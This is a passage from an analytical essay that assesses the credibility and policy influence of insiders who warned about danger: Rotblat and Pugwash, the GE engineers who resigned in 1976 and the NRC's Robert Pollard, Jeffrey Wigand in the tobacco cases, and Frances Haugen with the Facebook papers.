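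The civilian commission also ended Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). He had become the most influential scientist in Washington, and in 1949 he and his fellow advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing about his past communist associations, his false statements to security officers and his advice on the bomb. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

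Oppenheimer remained a government insider, and officials listened to him more than they ever had to Rotblat or Szilard. But he could advise on secret weapons only while officials let him see secret papers, so his opponents could silence him in government by cutting off that access, without winning the argument.

### From the manifesto to Pugwash

Back in Britain, Rotblat moved into medical physics, although Brown found that he continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people who were going to join the British bomb programme. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes his first attempt at organised influence, the Atomic Scientists' Association of 1946. When Britain decided to build its own bomb, the vice presidents closest to the government blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons, and the association lost its purpose.

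In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat deduced from an analysis of the dust how the bomb worked and why it produced so much fallout, details the American authorities were trying to conceal. He shared the finding with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was already alarmed. On 9 July 1955 Russell presented a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein just before his death, that warned of human extinction and called on scientists to meet. Rotblat was one of its eleven signatories.

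Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference because Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions. His authority that day came from having helped to build the bomb. He hadn't told the public that he had resigned from the project, so reporters could not take that sacrifice as evidence of his sincerity.

The first conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for it to be held there. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came, including four from the Soviet Union. Later conferences took their name from the village. Participants came by invitation and spoke for themselves, usually in private, without journalists.

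Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, explain how an imbalance between Western and Soviet participants made the meetings useful. The Western founders could criticise their governments freely, but officials distrusted them. The Soviet government chose its delegates for political reliability and briefed them before they travelled, so they had much less freedom but far better access to the Kremlin. A Western scientist who persuaded a Soviet delegate might therefore reach people in the Kremlin whom petitions could not.

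Rotblat and his colleagues had to protect Pugwash's reputation to keep this channel open. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that in the United States Pugwash attracted attention mainly when critics attacked it as a communist front. In 1960 the Soviet side invited Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat objected that joining would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he prevailed. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had formally presented the invitation, later thanked him privately.

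The organisers also distanced themselves from Eaton, whose friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become an embarrassment, and this left them short of money. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), the American group wanted a budget of $50,000 in 1963 but usually had to manage on about half that. Russell, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling, all of whom the leadership found troublesome, gradually became less involved. Meanwhile, Western governments began to see the meetings as useful, and people close to those governments, such as Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, started to attend.

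### Did it change policy?

Pugwash is usually credited with helping bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who thought the conferences had produced ideas that shaped the treaty. The literature review that Karnofsky summarises quotes people close to the negotiations who gave Pugwash direct credit. British Pugwash (2025) makes the same claim for its own organisation.

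But there were many other pressures for a test ban. Fallout had frightened the public, especially after a survey found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Pauling's 1957 appeal against testing gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Governments also had their own scientific channel, a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva on how to detect secret tests. The Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) gives the decisive role to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the speech that won Khrushchev over. In slides for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes the treaty as an environmental measure that did not control arms.

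Kraft and Sachse doubt that anyone can settle how much Pugwash contributed. Its leaders avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, which let officials talk freely but left much less evidence of what the talks achieved. Many government records also remain secret.

The case for influence is stronger for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because it involves a named person, a particular argument and a plausible way for that argument to reach the Soviet government. American participants argued that such defences would undermine deterrence, because each side relied on being able to strike back. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov disagreed at a conference in India in 1964. British Pugwash reports that he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year, and that he opposed missile defences in public in 1969, a month before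 the arms talks began. However, Millionshchikov led the Soviet group, and by 1972 he was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting it, so he had a motive to make the meetings look valuable. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study, suggests that the discussions made Soviet negotiators keener on broad limits, but that bargaining might have produced the treaty without them.

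Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of their influence because he was complimenting the founder of Pugwash, but one of the advisers Gorbachev had in mind, Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended its conferences.

Where Pugwash probably did matter, people who still had access to power carried its arguments into government. Rotblat helped give them a place to meet and a reason to trust one another, but he probably could have done that without leaving Los Alamos early. Rabinowitch, who drew up the first conference's agenda with him, had stayed on the project and signed the Franck Report. Rotblat's departure in 1944 did not slow the bomb, inform any outsider or start an argument among his colleagues. It let him stop taking part in work he no longer believed in, as he had asked to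 do.

The quiet method also limited what Pugwash could ask for. American and Soviet delegates in the 1960s started from deterrence, while the Japanese group wanted abolition. A contributor to Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* complains that arms control made nuclear weapons more acceptable by making them seem manageable, which is close to Thomson's complaint about officials who gave way in order to stay effective. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms and, in the longer run, to eliminate them, but the United States and Russia still had thousands each.

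## The General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976

On 2 February 1976, engineers Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric (GE), one of the two biggest American builders of nuclear reactors. Unlike Rotblat, who left the bomb project quietly and alone, they called in the press and announced that they would campaign full time to restrict nuclear power. They made claims specific enough for the government to check within weeks. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 later tested some of those claims again.

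### Leaving in front of the press

The three were middle managers in San Jose, California. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard had designed control rooms and Minor had designed safety and control systems. Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containments, the sealed structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Minor told reporters that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shaken him, because he "thought we had built in overkill". All three also objected to India's test of an atomic bomb and to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa.

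In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) added that reactors would soon use up the limited supply of uranium and force a switch to plutonium, which can be used to make bombs. The engineers' jobs gave them some authority on safety systems, but they knew little more about uranium supplies and foreign policy than a careful newspaper reader did.

The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. A GE spokesman said they had never mentioned "any broad concern" about their work or nuclear power. Both statements could be true, since an engineer can report a dozen defects to his manager without saying the company should stop building reactors.

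Three weeks earlier, Robert Pollard had left the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where he managed the review of Indian Point, a group of reactors north of New York City. According to an NRC press release (1976), he handed in his resignation on 13 January, a few minutes before Mike Wallace of CBS told the commission's chairman, William Anders, about it in a filmed interview. CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) quoted Pollard as saying he could not "in conscience remain silent". Anders and the head of reactor regulation still talked to him at length, and the commission began two inquiries, one into his technical claims and the other into how staff could get their concerns to senior managers.

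### The Mark I containment

The engineers' most lasting dispute with GE concerned the Mark I, its oldest standard containment. When a large pipe breaks in a boiling-water reactor, the escaping water turns to steam. A "dry" containment is big and strong enough to hold the steam. The Mark I instead pipes the steam into a doughnut-shaped tank of water, the torus, where it condenses, so the structure can be much smaller.

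While testing a later model, GE learned that the first rush of air and steam could throw the water about violently and put loads on the torus that the original design had not allowed for. The utilities that owned Mark I plants hired GE to find out whether their containments could withstand these loads. Bridenbaugh worked on that review and came to think the plants should shut down until the review was finished.

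On 19 and 20 February, just after the engineers testified to Congress, NRC staff met the owners' representatives in San Jose. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on February 26, 1976* (1976) records that the staff learned the welds at the top of the columns supporting the torus had a smaller safety margin than other parts of the containment. The NRC asked the owners to restore a safety factor of at least two, and they agreed to do so by 1 March. They would keep the air pressure around the reactor at least one pound per square inch higher than in the torus. This pushes water down the connecting pipes, so less water would be forced out of them in an accident.

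Permanent repairs took much longer. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes criteria issued in July 1980 to "restore the originally intended design safety margins". This confirms that the margins had been too small, but whether the plants should have shut down in the meantime was a judgement about how likely a large pipe break was. The owners had begun their study before anyone resigned. The hearings may have made the NRC more impatient with the owners, but its summary of the meeting doesn't mention the engineers.

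Some regulators had worried about this kind of containment for years. Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, recommended that the government discourage such designs and eventually stop accepting them. Joseph Hendrie, another safety official, replied that the idea was attractive, but that a ban would throw the operation of licensed plants into question and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power" (Hendrie, 1972). Hendrie was the NRC's chairman by the time the two memos caused a stir in 1978. He later wrote to a senator that his internal notes from those years were often cryptic and that outsiders could easily misread them (NRC, 1980). The memos were still good corroboration, because two officials had written them more than three years before the engineers resigned, but they supported a general doubt about small containments more than Bridenbaugh's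 particular worry about the torus.

### Were the problems new?

All four engineers testified to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 February. The campaigner Ralph Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, called its chairman, Senator John Pastore, the leading booster of atomic power. The three engineers from GE said the combined defects in design, construction and operation made a serious accident certain, with only its time and place unknown.

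Anders asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to examine the engineers' claims. The NRC's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a transcript of one of the committee's meetings, shows GE replying point by point. The company often accepted the engineers' facts but disputed their conclusions.

| Engineers' concern | What GE accepted | What GE disputed |
|---|---|---|
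| Cracks in the pipes that spread water inside the reactor | Inspectors found them at 6 of 20 plants, and nobody could detect them while a plant was running | A serious break would show up as uneven power |
| Vibration damaging parts of the core | It had happened, and affected plants had cut their power and plugged the holes that caused it | The repair did not require dangerous drilling into used fuel |
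| Cracks in the mechanism that moves the control rods | They existed | No mechanism had failed to work, even in tests to six times its expected life |
| Control rods losing the boron that stops the reaction | Some test rods had failed at one plant | No ordinary rods had lost any |

If a reactor loses its cooling water, its core spray system uses rings of nozzles to spray more water over the core. The engineers complained that GE had measured the spray pattern in cold air, although European tests suggested that steam could disrupt it. GE's Pat Marriott agreed that the full-scale pattern tests used air at room temperature. He also said that GE had known since May 1974 about Swedish tests in which some sprays narrowed in steam. GE's own tests then found large effects on some nozzles and almost none on others. Marriott argued that these effects hardly mattered, because dozens of sprays overlapped,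 each reactor had two separate spray systems, and water rising from below would cool the core anyway.

Another GE manager, Gail Ross, told the same meeting that efforts to discredit the industry had not produced "a single new issue". The panel's chairman had already called core spray a new topic for the committee. In a letter to Congress, *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, Moeller (1976) listed six matters that the committee had not considered before, at least in the form the engineers raised them. NRC staff had looked at four of them, decided that they were not a problem and never told the committee. GE and the staff had also discussed core spray in September 1974, but the minutes had not reached the committee. The staff still thought the new spray results raised no significant safety concern, though GE was continuing to study its earliest reactors.

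The engineers gave outside experts information that the company and the regulator had failed to pass on. GE and the NRC staff agreed about nearly everything, but they had been working on these problems together for years, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

Pollard's complaint was also largely about problems the NRC already knew of. Pollard (1976) said in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* that many pipes at Indian Point 3 lacked the valve arrangements that regulations specified for sealing the containment. When he asked colleagues why, they said that they knew about the problem, that other plants had it too, and that it was too late to require changes. He also warned that water could submerge important valves after an accident, and that backup electrical cables ran too close to the primary ones.

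The NRC (1976) told a congressman that Pollard's points "are not new" and that a special task group had found that each had received adequate consideration. This was a weak answer, because Pollard's complaint was that the commission had known about these problems and accepted them. The records conflict on how strongly the advisory committee had objected at the time. Pollard quoted an NRC staff document that described some committee members as "appalled" by Indian Point 2's electrical systems in 1970. Moeller reported that the committee's minutes did not contain the word, but he confirmed that members had been dissatisfied and said the owner had then made several changes.

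### The Creative Initiative Foundation

Critics could attack the GE engineers' shared affiliation more easily than their views on spray nozzles. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian spiritual movement that taught reverence for life, and other members had set up a group to campaign against nuclear power. TIME reported that nobody doubted the men's sincerity, but that some scientists suspected the timing of their resignations was political. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes and discussions might have "sensitized" the engineers to the hazards.

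Critics raised a similar suspicion about Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic in 2026, and the experiments on biased speakers suggest that resigning does little to answer such suspicions. Bridenbaugh's answer was quite good, though. A discussion group might lead an engineer to take a risk more seriously, but it can't weaken a weld. The foundation's influence was a reason to be sceptical of the engineers' overall verdict on nuclear power, which rested partly on values, but a much weaker reason to ignore defects that inspectors could check.

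Pollard worked for a different organisation and studied reactors from a different manufacturer, so his resignation supported the engineers' general charge that the industry tolerated known problems, but not their specific claims about GE's equipment.

### Proposition 15

The three engineers deliberately timed their resignations to come before California's vote on Proposition 15 on 8 June 1976, and they went straight from GE to the campaign for the measure. It would have barred new nuclear plants and forced existing ones to cut their output unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of the state legislature agreed that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely.

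Voters rejected it by about two to one. A few days earlier, Governor Jerry Brown had signed three milder laws. The most important stopped California from approving new plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel, and the third called for a study of building reactors underground. Plants already under construction were exempt.

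Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Bridenbaugh from a campaign group that worked with him, credits the initiative with the waste law, which is still in force. The threat of Proposition 15 probably helped the milder laws pass, and those laws gave hesitant voters a reason to reject the proposition. The engineers' share of the credit is much less certain, because legislators had been holding hearings on the measure since 1975. The waste law also did not address any of the defects the engineers knew about from their work. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 as an economic measure, because only the federal government could regulate reactor safety.

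### From employees to expert witnesses

The three then founded a consultancy, MHB Technical Associates, named after their initials. It worked for governments and for opponents of particular plants, including a Swedish energy commission, the governor of California in the dispute over Diablo Canyon, and Suffolk County, New York, which was fighting the Shoreham plant. In licensing hearings they could study technical documents, and the utilities' lawyers could cross-examine them. This kept their knowledge more current than that of most people who leave an industry. But they now earned their living mainly from clients who wanted criticism of nuclear plants, which gave listeners a new reason to wonder whether they were biased.

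GE treated the engineers who resigned as opponents. Its managers answered "the ex-GE engineers" in detail, but addressed their answers to the government's experts, not to the engineers. The colleagues who had stayed kept working on spray nozzles and the Mark I.

The engineers also advised on *The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which a misleading gauge leads operators to nearly uncover a reactor's core. It opened on 16 March 1979, twelve days before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

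### After Three Mile Island

A valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. A presidential commission blamed inadequate training and a confusing control room, among other things, and found that the simulator used for training could not reproduce what the operators had faced.

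Two of the six matters on Moeller's list in 1976 were the need to update training simulators and the case for standardising control rooms to reduce human error. These two were the engineers' best predictions, and they came from the field in which Hubbard and Minor had spent their careers. NRC staff had considered the simulators and decided they were not a problem. After the accident, the NRC made utilities review their control rooms and improve training.

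The accident at Three Mile Island didn't exactly match the engineers' warnings, because standard control rooms could all have had the same misleading light. The reactor also came from another manufacturer, and none of the GE defects played a part. Its large dry containment held, and little radiation escaped. The engineers were right that a serious accident was coming, but one accident could not show that it had been certain.

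Minor's forecast about fuel has turned out badly. Uranium stayed plentiful, and the United States never moved to a plutonium economy.

According to TIME's *Weighing the Evidence*, Pollard had called Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen", and the owner's chairman had replied that it had run for twelve years without harming the public. Units 2 and 3 ran until 2020 and 2021 without a catastrophe, but that is only about 90 reactor-years, too few to prove much. The advisory committee's goal in 1976 was less than one accident with serious public consequences per million reactor-years. Even if the true risk had been a thousand times that rate, the chance of no such accident in 90 reactor-years would have been about 91%. Later changes to the plants may also have reduced the danger.

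### After Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three cores melted, and journalists began writing about the San Jose engineers again. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* credited Bridenbaugh with doubting that the Mark I could contain the pressure of a meltdown. But the 1976 dispute was mainly about the surge of water in the moments after a pipe breaks. At Fukushima, pressure built over hours or days because the operators had no power to cool the reactors. Hydrogen then leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded.

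A small containment is a disadvantage in both kinds of accident, because steam and gas have less room to expand. Fukushima therefore supported Hanauer's preference for other designs more than the engineers' claim about the torus. A bigger containment might have given the operators more time, but it would not have restored power. In 2011, the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 23 working reactors with Mark I containments in the United States. The NRC ordered their owners to install more reliable vents for releasing pressure.

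After the Fukushima accident, Bridenbaugh said he believed the flaws that led him to resign had since been corrected at the plant. He still thought the Mark I was somewhat more likely than other containments to fail in a severe accident.

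## Insiders with documents: Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen

The General Electric engineers mostly asked people to trust their expertise. Jeffrey Wigand, who had run research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, made accusations that outsiders could check against thousands of pages of company files. Haugen copied hers before she left. The most important papers in Wigand's case came from someone else, so they supported his account more strongly, but his own influence is harder to measure.

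### Dismissal and a second secrecy agreement

Brown & Williamson, America's third-largest cigarette maker, hired Wigand in January 1989 to help develop a less dangerous cigarette. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, Wigand (2007) described a meeting that September where the parent company's scientists openly agreed that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused disease. He said a company lawyer who had not attended then cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half. A few months later, the parent company arranged for lawyers to review all scientific communications. Wigand stayed for three more years. He was earning $300,000 a year, and one of his daughters needed expensive medical care.

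Wigand's last dispute with the company was over coumarin, a flavouring it had removed from cigarettes but still put in pipe tobacco. In 1992 a draft government report classed coumarin as a carcinogen, and Wigand asked the company's president, Thomas Sandefur, to take it out. According to Wigand, Sandefur told him to look for a substitute but refused to remove coumarin in the meantime because that would hurt sales. Sandefur became chief executive in early 1993 and had Wigand fired that March, citing poor performance.

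Wigand had raised concerns inside the company, but he did not choose to leave. Losing his job was therefore not evidence of sincerity, and it gave him an obvious grudge. In her long magazine profile *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner (1996) observes that revenge and anger often drive whistleblowers. She found Wigand prickly and isolated, but saw little reason to doubt his science.

In September 1993 Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for telling another employee about his pay, and stopped his severance payments and his family's health insurance. It restored them only after he signed a much stricter agreement, which barred him from discussing the company's internal affairs unless one of its lawyers was present or had approved his words in advance.

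When congressional investigators asked for his help in early 1994, Wigand told the company, as the agreement required. Two anonymous phone calls threatening his daughters followed, though he said he did not know where they came from. In April he watched Sandefur and six other tobacco executives tell Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. He began secretly visiting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under the code name "Research", to teach its officials about cigarette design and explain documents they already had. The officials could check much of what he told them, so he was useful to them more than a year before the public had any reason to form an opinion of him.

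### A subpoena and a broadcast

In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for *60 Minutes*, a CBS news programme. CBS then cancelled it for fear that Brown & Williamson would sue for "tortious interference", or inducing him to break his contract, which the company could do even if everything he said was true. Wigand pointed out that the family that controlled CBS also controlled another cigarette maker, Lorillard. That was a conflict of interest, but the threat of a multibillion-dollar lawsuit could explain the decision on its own.

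Mississippi, which was suing thirteen tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, got around the contract by subpoenaing Wigand to testify. He gave sworn pretrial testimony in November 1995, although a Kentucky court had threatened to hold him in contempt if he did. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reports that the Mississippi judge sealed the testimony. Somebody leaked it to the Wall Street Journal, which published it in January 1996, and CBS then decided it could run the interview.

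A witness who lies in a deposition risks prosecution, so Wigand's sworn account deserved more weight than his television interview. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* noted that the company's lawyers had not yet cross-examined him. His own lawyer, Richard Scruggs, was also Mississippi's lead lawyer and would be paid only if the state won. PBS reported that Scruggs had staked his net worth of more than $9 million on the case. This gave him a strong interest in Wigand being believed, and it also let Mississippi bring a suit on which it was too cautious to spend taxpayers' money.

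### The dossier

Brown & Williamson responded mainly by attacking Wigand's character. Its investigators questioned his old friends, and Time's *Tobacco Blues* describes two investigators turning up at a former colleague's home to ask for help with a "personality sketch". The company's lawyers compiled about 500 pages of allegations, which John Scanlon, a New York publicist, took to journalists. PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR* gives the document's title as "The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record". The accusations ranged from shoplifting to a false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning.

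The Wall Street Journal investigated the main accusations against Wigand and concluded that many of the serious ones had "scanty or contradictory evidence" behind them. A transcript of the *60 Minutes* broadcast of 4 February 1996, which Senator Lautenberg put on the record in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (Lautenberg, 1996), quotes this conclusion. The allegation that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was demonstrably untrue. The company's lawyer insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

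CBS also found that the dossier left out the company's own good appraisals of Wigand's first three years. His fourth-year appraisal was poor. A flattering letter from the personnel director was weaker evidence in his favour than it looked, because the company had negotiated its wording with Wigand's lawyer.

CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 in 1994 to interpret leaked papers from another tobacco company, Philip Morris, and had promised to cover his liability in the Brown & Williamson lawsuit. These ties were fair reasons to check his story against other sources. The dossier might also have been a fair reason to doubt his account of conversations that only he and Sandefur had heard. But even if he lied habitually, he could not have altered reports that company scientists wrote before he arrived.

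### What the company's papers supported

Those reports came from Merrill Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. He had secretly copied several thousand pages. *Documents*, an encyclopedia article, says a box of them reached the University of California, San Francisco, less than a month after the executives' testimony in April 1994. The company went to court to get the documents back and failed. At first, PBS reports, only one person at a time could read them in the university library, and journalists had to join a waiting list. The university put them on the internet in July 1995.

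That month the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles on them. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the series, which also drew on papers from Congress and from a former officer of the parent company. Another article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined industry lawyers' role in choosing which scientific projects to fund. In October, *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995) reported on two internal Brown & Williamson studies describing how cigarette makers used ammonia compounds to deliver nicotine more effectively.

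By the time of the broadcast, some of Wigand's charges had much better support than others.

| Wigand's charge | Support besides his word | Company or industry answer |
|---|---|---|
| Executives knew nicotine was addictive | Leaked reports and memos going back 30 years | Sandefur swore that he did not believe it was |
| Ammonia made nicotine act faster | A company manual and two internal reports | The industry denied using nicotine levels to keep smokers hooked |
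| Coumarin stayed in pipe tobacco | Company documents recording its use until at least 1992 | It had since gone, and had never endangered smokers |
| A lawyer rewrote the 1989 minutes | Evidence that lawyers controlled other research | The lawyer denied it under oath |
| Sandefur told him to stop discussing a safer cigarette | None in the broadcast | Company lawyers called it false |

On CBS, Wigand remembered the original minutes as about eighteen pages long, but he later told Congress they were twelve. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows why investigators would rather have both sets of minutes than anyone's memory of them.

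The leaked papers dated from 1950 to the 1980s, so Wigand had not written them, and he said the company had refused to show him such reports when he asked. They were therefore excellent corroboration of what he had heard from executives. But his testimony was not entirely independent of the papers, because Stanton Glantz, the San Francisco professor who led work on them, had asked him to review them in June 1995, two months before the CBS interview. When Wigand described what executives had known for decades, he may partly have been repeating what he had just read, though his account of his own arguments with Sandefur could not have come from the papers.

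### Who deserves credit for the settlement?

In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. The dates suggest that Wigand played a smaller role in this agreement than popular accounts often give him. Newspapers first reported on the leaked papers in May 1994, and Mississippi sued later that month, a year and a half before his deposition. Mississippi settled its case in 1997, before the national agreement.

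Court-ordered disclosure produced far more documents than Wigand or Williams could. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* describes how Minnesota's lawyers defeated the industry's confidentiality claims over millions of pages. Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, also broke with its competitors by settling with several states and admitting in 1997 that nicotine was addictive. The other companies then faced a hostile witness from within the industry as well as their own files.

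Wigand's main contribution was probably to explain the documents. Jurors could not easily follow a 1960s memo on nicotine chemistry, but he could tell them what the terms meant and whether managers still thought that way in 1992. He also helped the FDA build its case for regulating cigarettes. The agency claimed that power in 1996, lost it in 2000 when the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Brown & Williamson, and received it from Congress in 2009. The states would probably have won a large settlement without him. They would have found it much harder without the leaked documents, although they might eventually have obtained replacements through discovery.

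Wigand suffered heavily for speaking out. By 1996 he was teaching at a high school for $30,000 a year, a tenth of his old salary, with a sheriff's deputy at his classroom door. Somebody put a bullet in his mailbox, and his wife filed for divorce. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him only in June 1997, after, by his account, the state attorneys general threatened to abandon settlement talks unless it did.

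Wigand told Congress that no whistleblower law had protected him and that he would have spoken sooner if one had. His decision to speak would have been strong evidence of sincerity if he had known how much he would suffer for it, but he had not expected the attacks to go so far. The harm he did foresee helped keep him quiet for years while people went on smoking the company's cigarettes.

### Haugen and the Facebook papers

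Frances Haugen had more control over how she went public than Wigand did. She joined Facebook in 2019 to work on misinformation and left in May 2021, after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September. According to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), a report by a privacy campaign group, she also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors.

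Haugen's SEC complaints turned a broad worry about social media into a claim a regulator could test, that Facebook had told the public and its investors things its own research contradicted. Federal law protects people who report possible securities fraud to the commission, and a company cannot use a secrecy agreement to stop them, but the law did not clearly protect giving the papers to a newspaper. It also doesn't cover most fears about dangerous AI systems, which is why campaigners later sought a separate law. The complaints are much harder to connect with any later result than the newspaper articles are.

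On 5 October 2021 Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that she had joined Facebook because she thought it could bring out the best in people, but now believed its products harmed children, stoked division and weakened democracy (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021). She had been a product manager, and no company survey could settle the charge about democracy. Michigan Public (2021) reported her call for government regulation and described the leaked research more narrowly, as evidence that the company knew Instagram was bad for "some teens".

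Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives and had not worked on the subjects in question. This was a reasonable objection to her opinions about what executives intended, but a poor answer to the documents, because other Facebook employees who did know the subjects had written them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after a short time there and published no internal papers, so he could not answer the same objection by pointing to documents.

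Haugen suffered far less for her disclosure than Wigand had for his. Lawyers from a whistleblower charity helped her prepare, Facebook did not sue her, and she told the New York Times that early investments in cryptocurrency had left her financially secure. Her willingness to speak was therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than his, but readers of the documents did not need to rely on her sincerity.

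### What the studies found about teenagers

The best-known internal slide stated that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook's September 2021 rebuttal also noted that, for eleven of twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the teenage girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Body image was the exception. Some of the research involved only about forty teenagers.

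These studies mostly asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them. A girl may blame the app for a bad mood that something else caused, or not notice that the app is affecting her. Without a comparable group who stopped using Instagram, researchers could not say how much harm it caused. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg made this objection in the New York Times within days of the hearing.

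But averages can hide serious harm to a minority. If an app makes 20% of distressed users feel worse and 30% feel better, the company still has good reason to find out who the 20% are. The studies were also good evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues, which matters a great deal when the accusation is that the company misled parents. Tobacco was an easier case because independent scientists had established decades earlier that cigarettes kill, so the company files were needed only to prove deceit. The Facebook papers could support a charge of concealment, but they left the size of the harm uncertain.

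Four years after Haugen's leak, a lawsuit made public a study that came closer to a proper test. Court filings released in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the project and said its method was flawed because participants' existing beliefs about Facebook could have shaped their answers. This is a real difficulty, since people know when they have given up Facebook, but it was as much a reason to design a better experiment as a reason to stop.

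### Laws abroad and lawsuits at home

Facebook made its quickest concession in late September 2021, before Haugen had revealed her name, when it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under thirteen. Attorneys general from 44 states and territories had asked it in May to drop the plan, so the leak added to existing pressure.

The European Union's Digital Services Act became law in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023. The European law makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The British law lets the communications regulator fine companies that fail to protect children from harmful material. Haugen gave evidence to legislators working on both. She can't be the reason the laws exist, because the European Commission proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government published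 a draft in May 2021, before she went public. But she may have helped the laws' supporters resist attempts to weaken them.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. The Senate approved a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it before the session ended. Haugen had evidently not divided the senators by party, but disputes over free speech and over how much power to leave to the states stopped the bill.

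State attorneys general could use their own investigative powers without waiting for Congress. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They accused it of designing features that kept children hooked, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under thirteen without their parents' consent.

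Meta had already lost two jury trials when the states' case began. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against it on consecutive days in March 2026. The Los Angeles case also involved YouTube. A nearly $1 billion judgment in New Mexico followed in August.

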